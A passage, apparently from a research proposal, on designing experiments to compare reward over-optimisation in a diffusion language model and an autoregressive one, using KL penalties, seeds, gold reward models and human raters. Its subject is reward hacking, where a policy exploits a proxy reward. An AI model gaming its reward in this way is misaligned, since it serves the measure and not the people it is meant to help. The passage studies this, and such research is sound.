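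The two models should also be trained on the same data as far as possible. LLaDA and LLaMA3 are similar in size but were trained on different data, so a difference between them might not come from diffusion. The runs should cover several random seeds and KL penalty strengths, including no penalty, and each should continue well past the peak. The amount of preference data should also vary, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often took the reward model as given, without examining how much drift its data could support.

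Human raters should compare a sample of the responses at several checkpoints, because the gold reward model can have its own blind spots. The DNA experiment shows what can happen when the judge and the training reward learn from similar data. A few hundred comparisons per checkpoint would be enough to detect a large decline.

If the gold scores of both models peaked at about the same value of exact drift, developers could apply much of what they know about over-optimisation in autoregressive models to diffusion models. If the diffusion model's gold score peaked at a lower drift, that would point to a weakness in how it generates text or in the training method. If the diffusion model's loss kept improving while both reward scores stayed flat, the trainer would be optimising the probability estimate instead of the responses.
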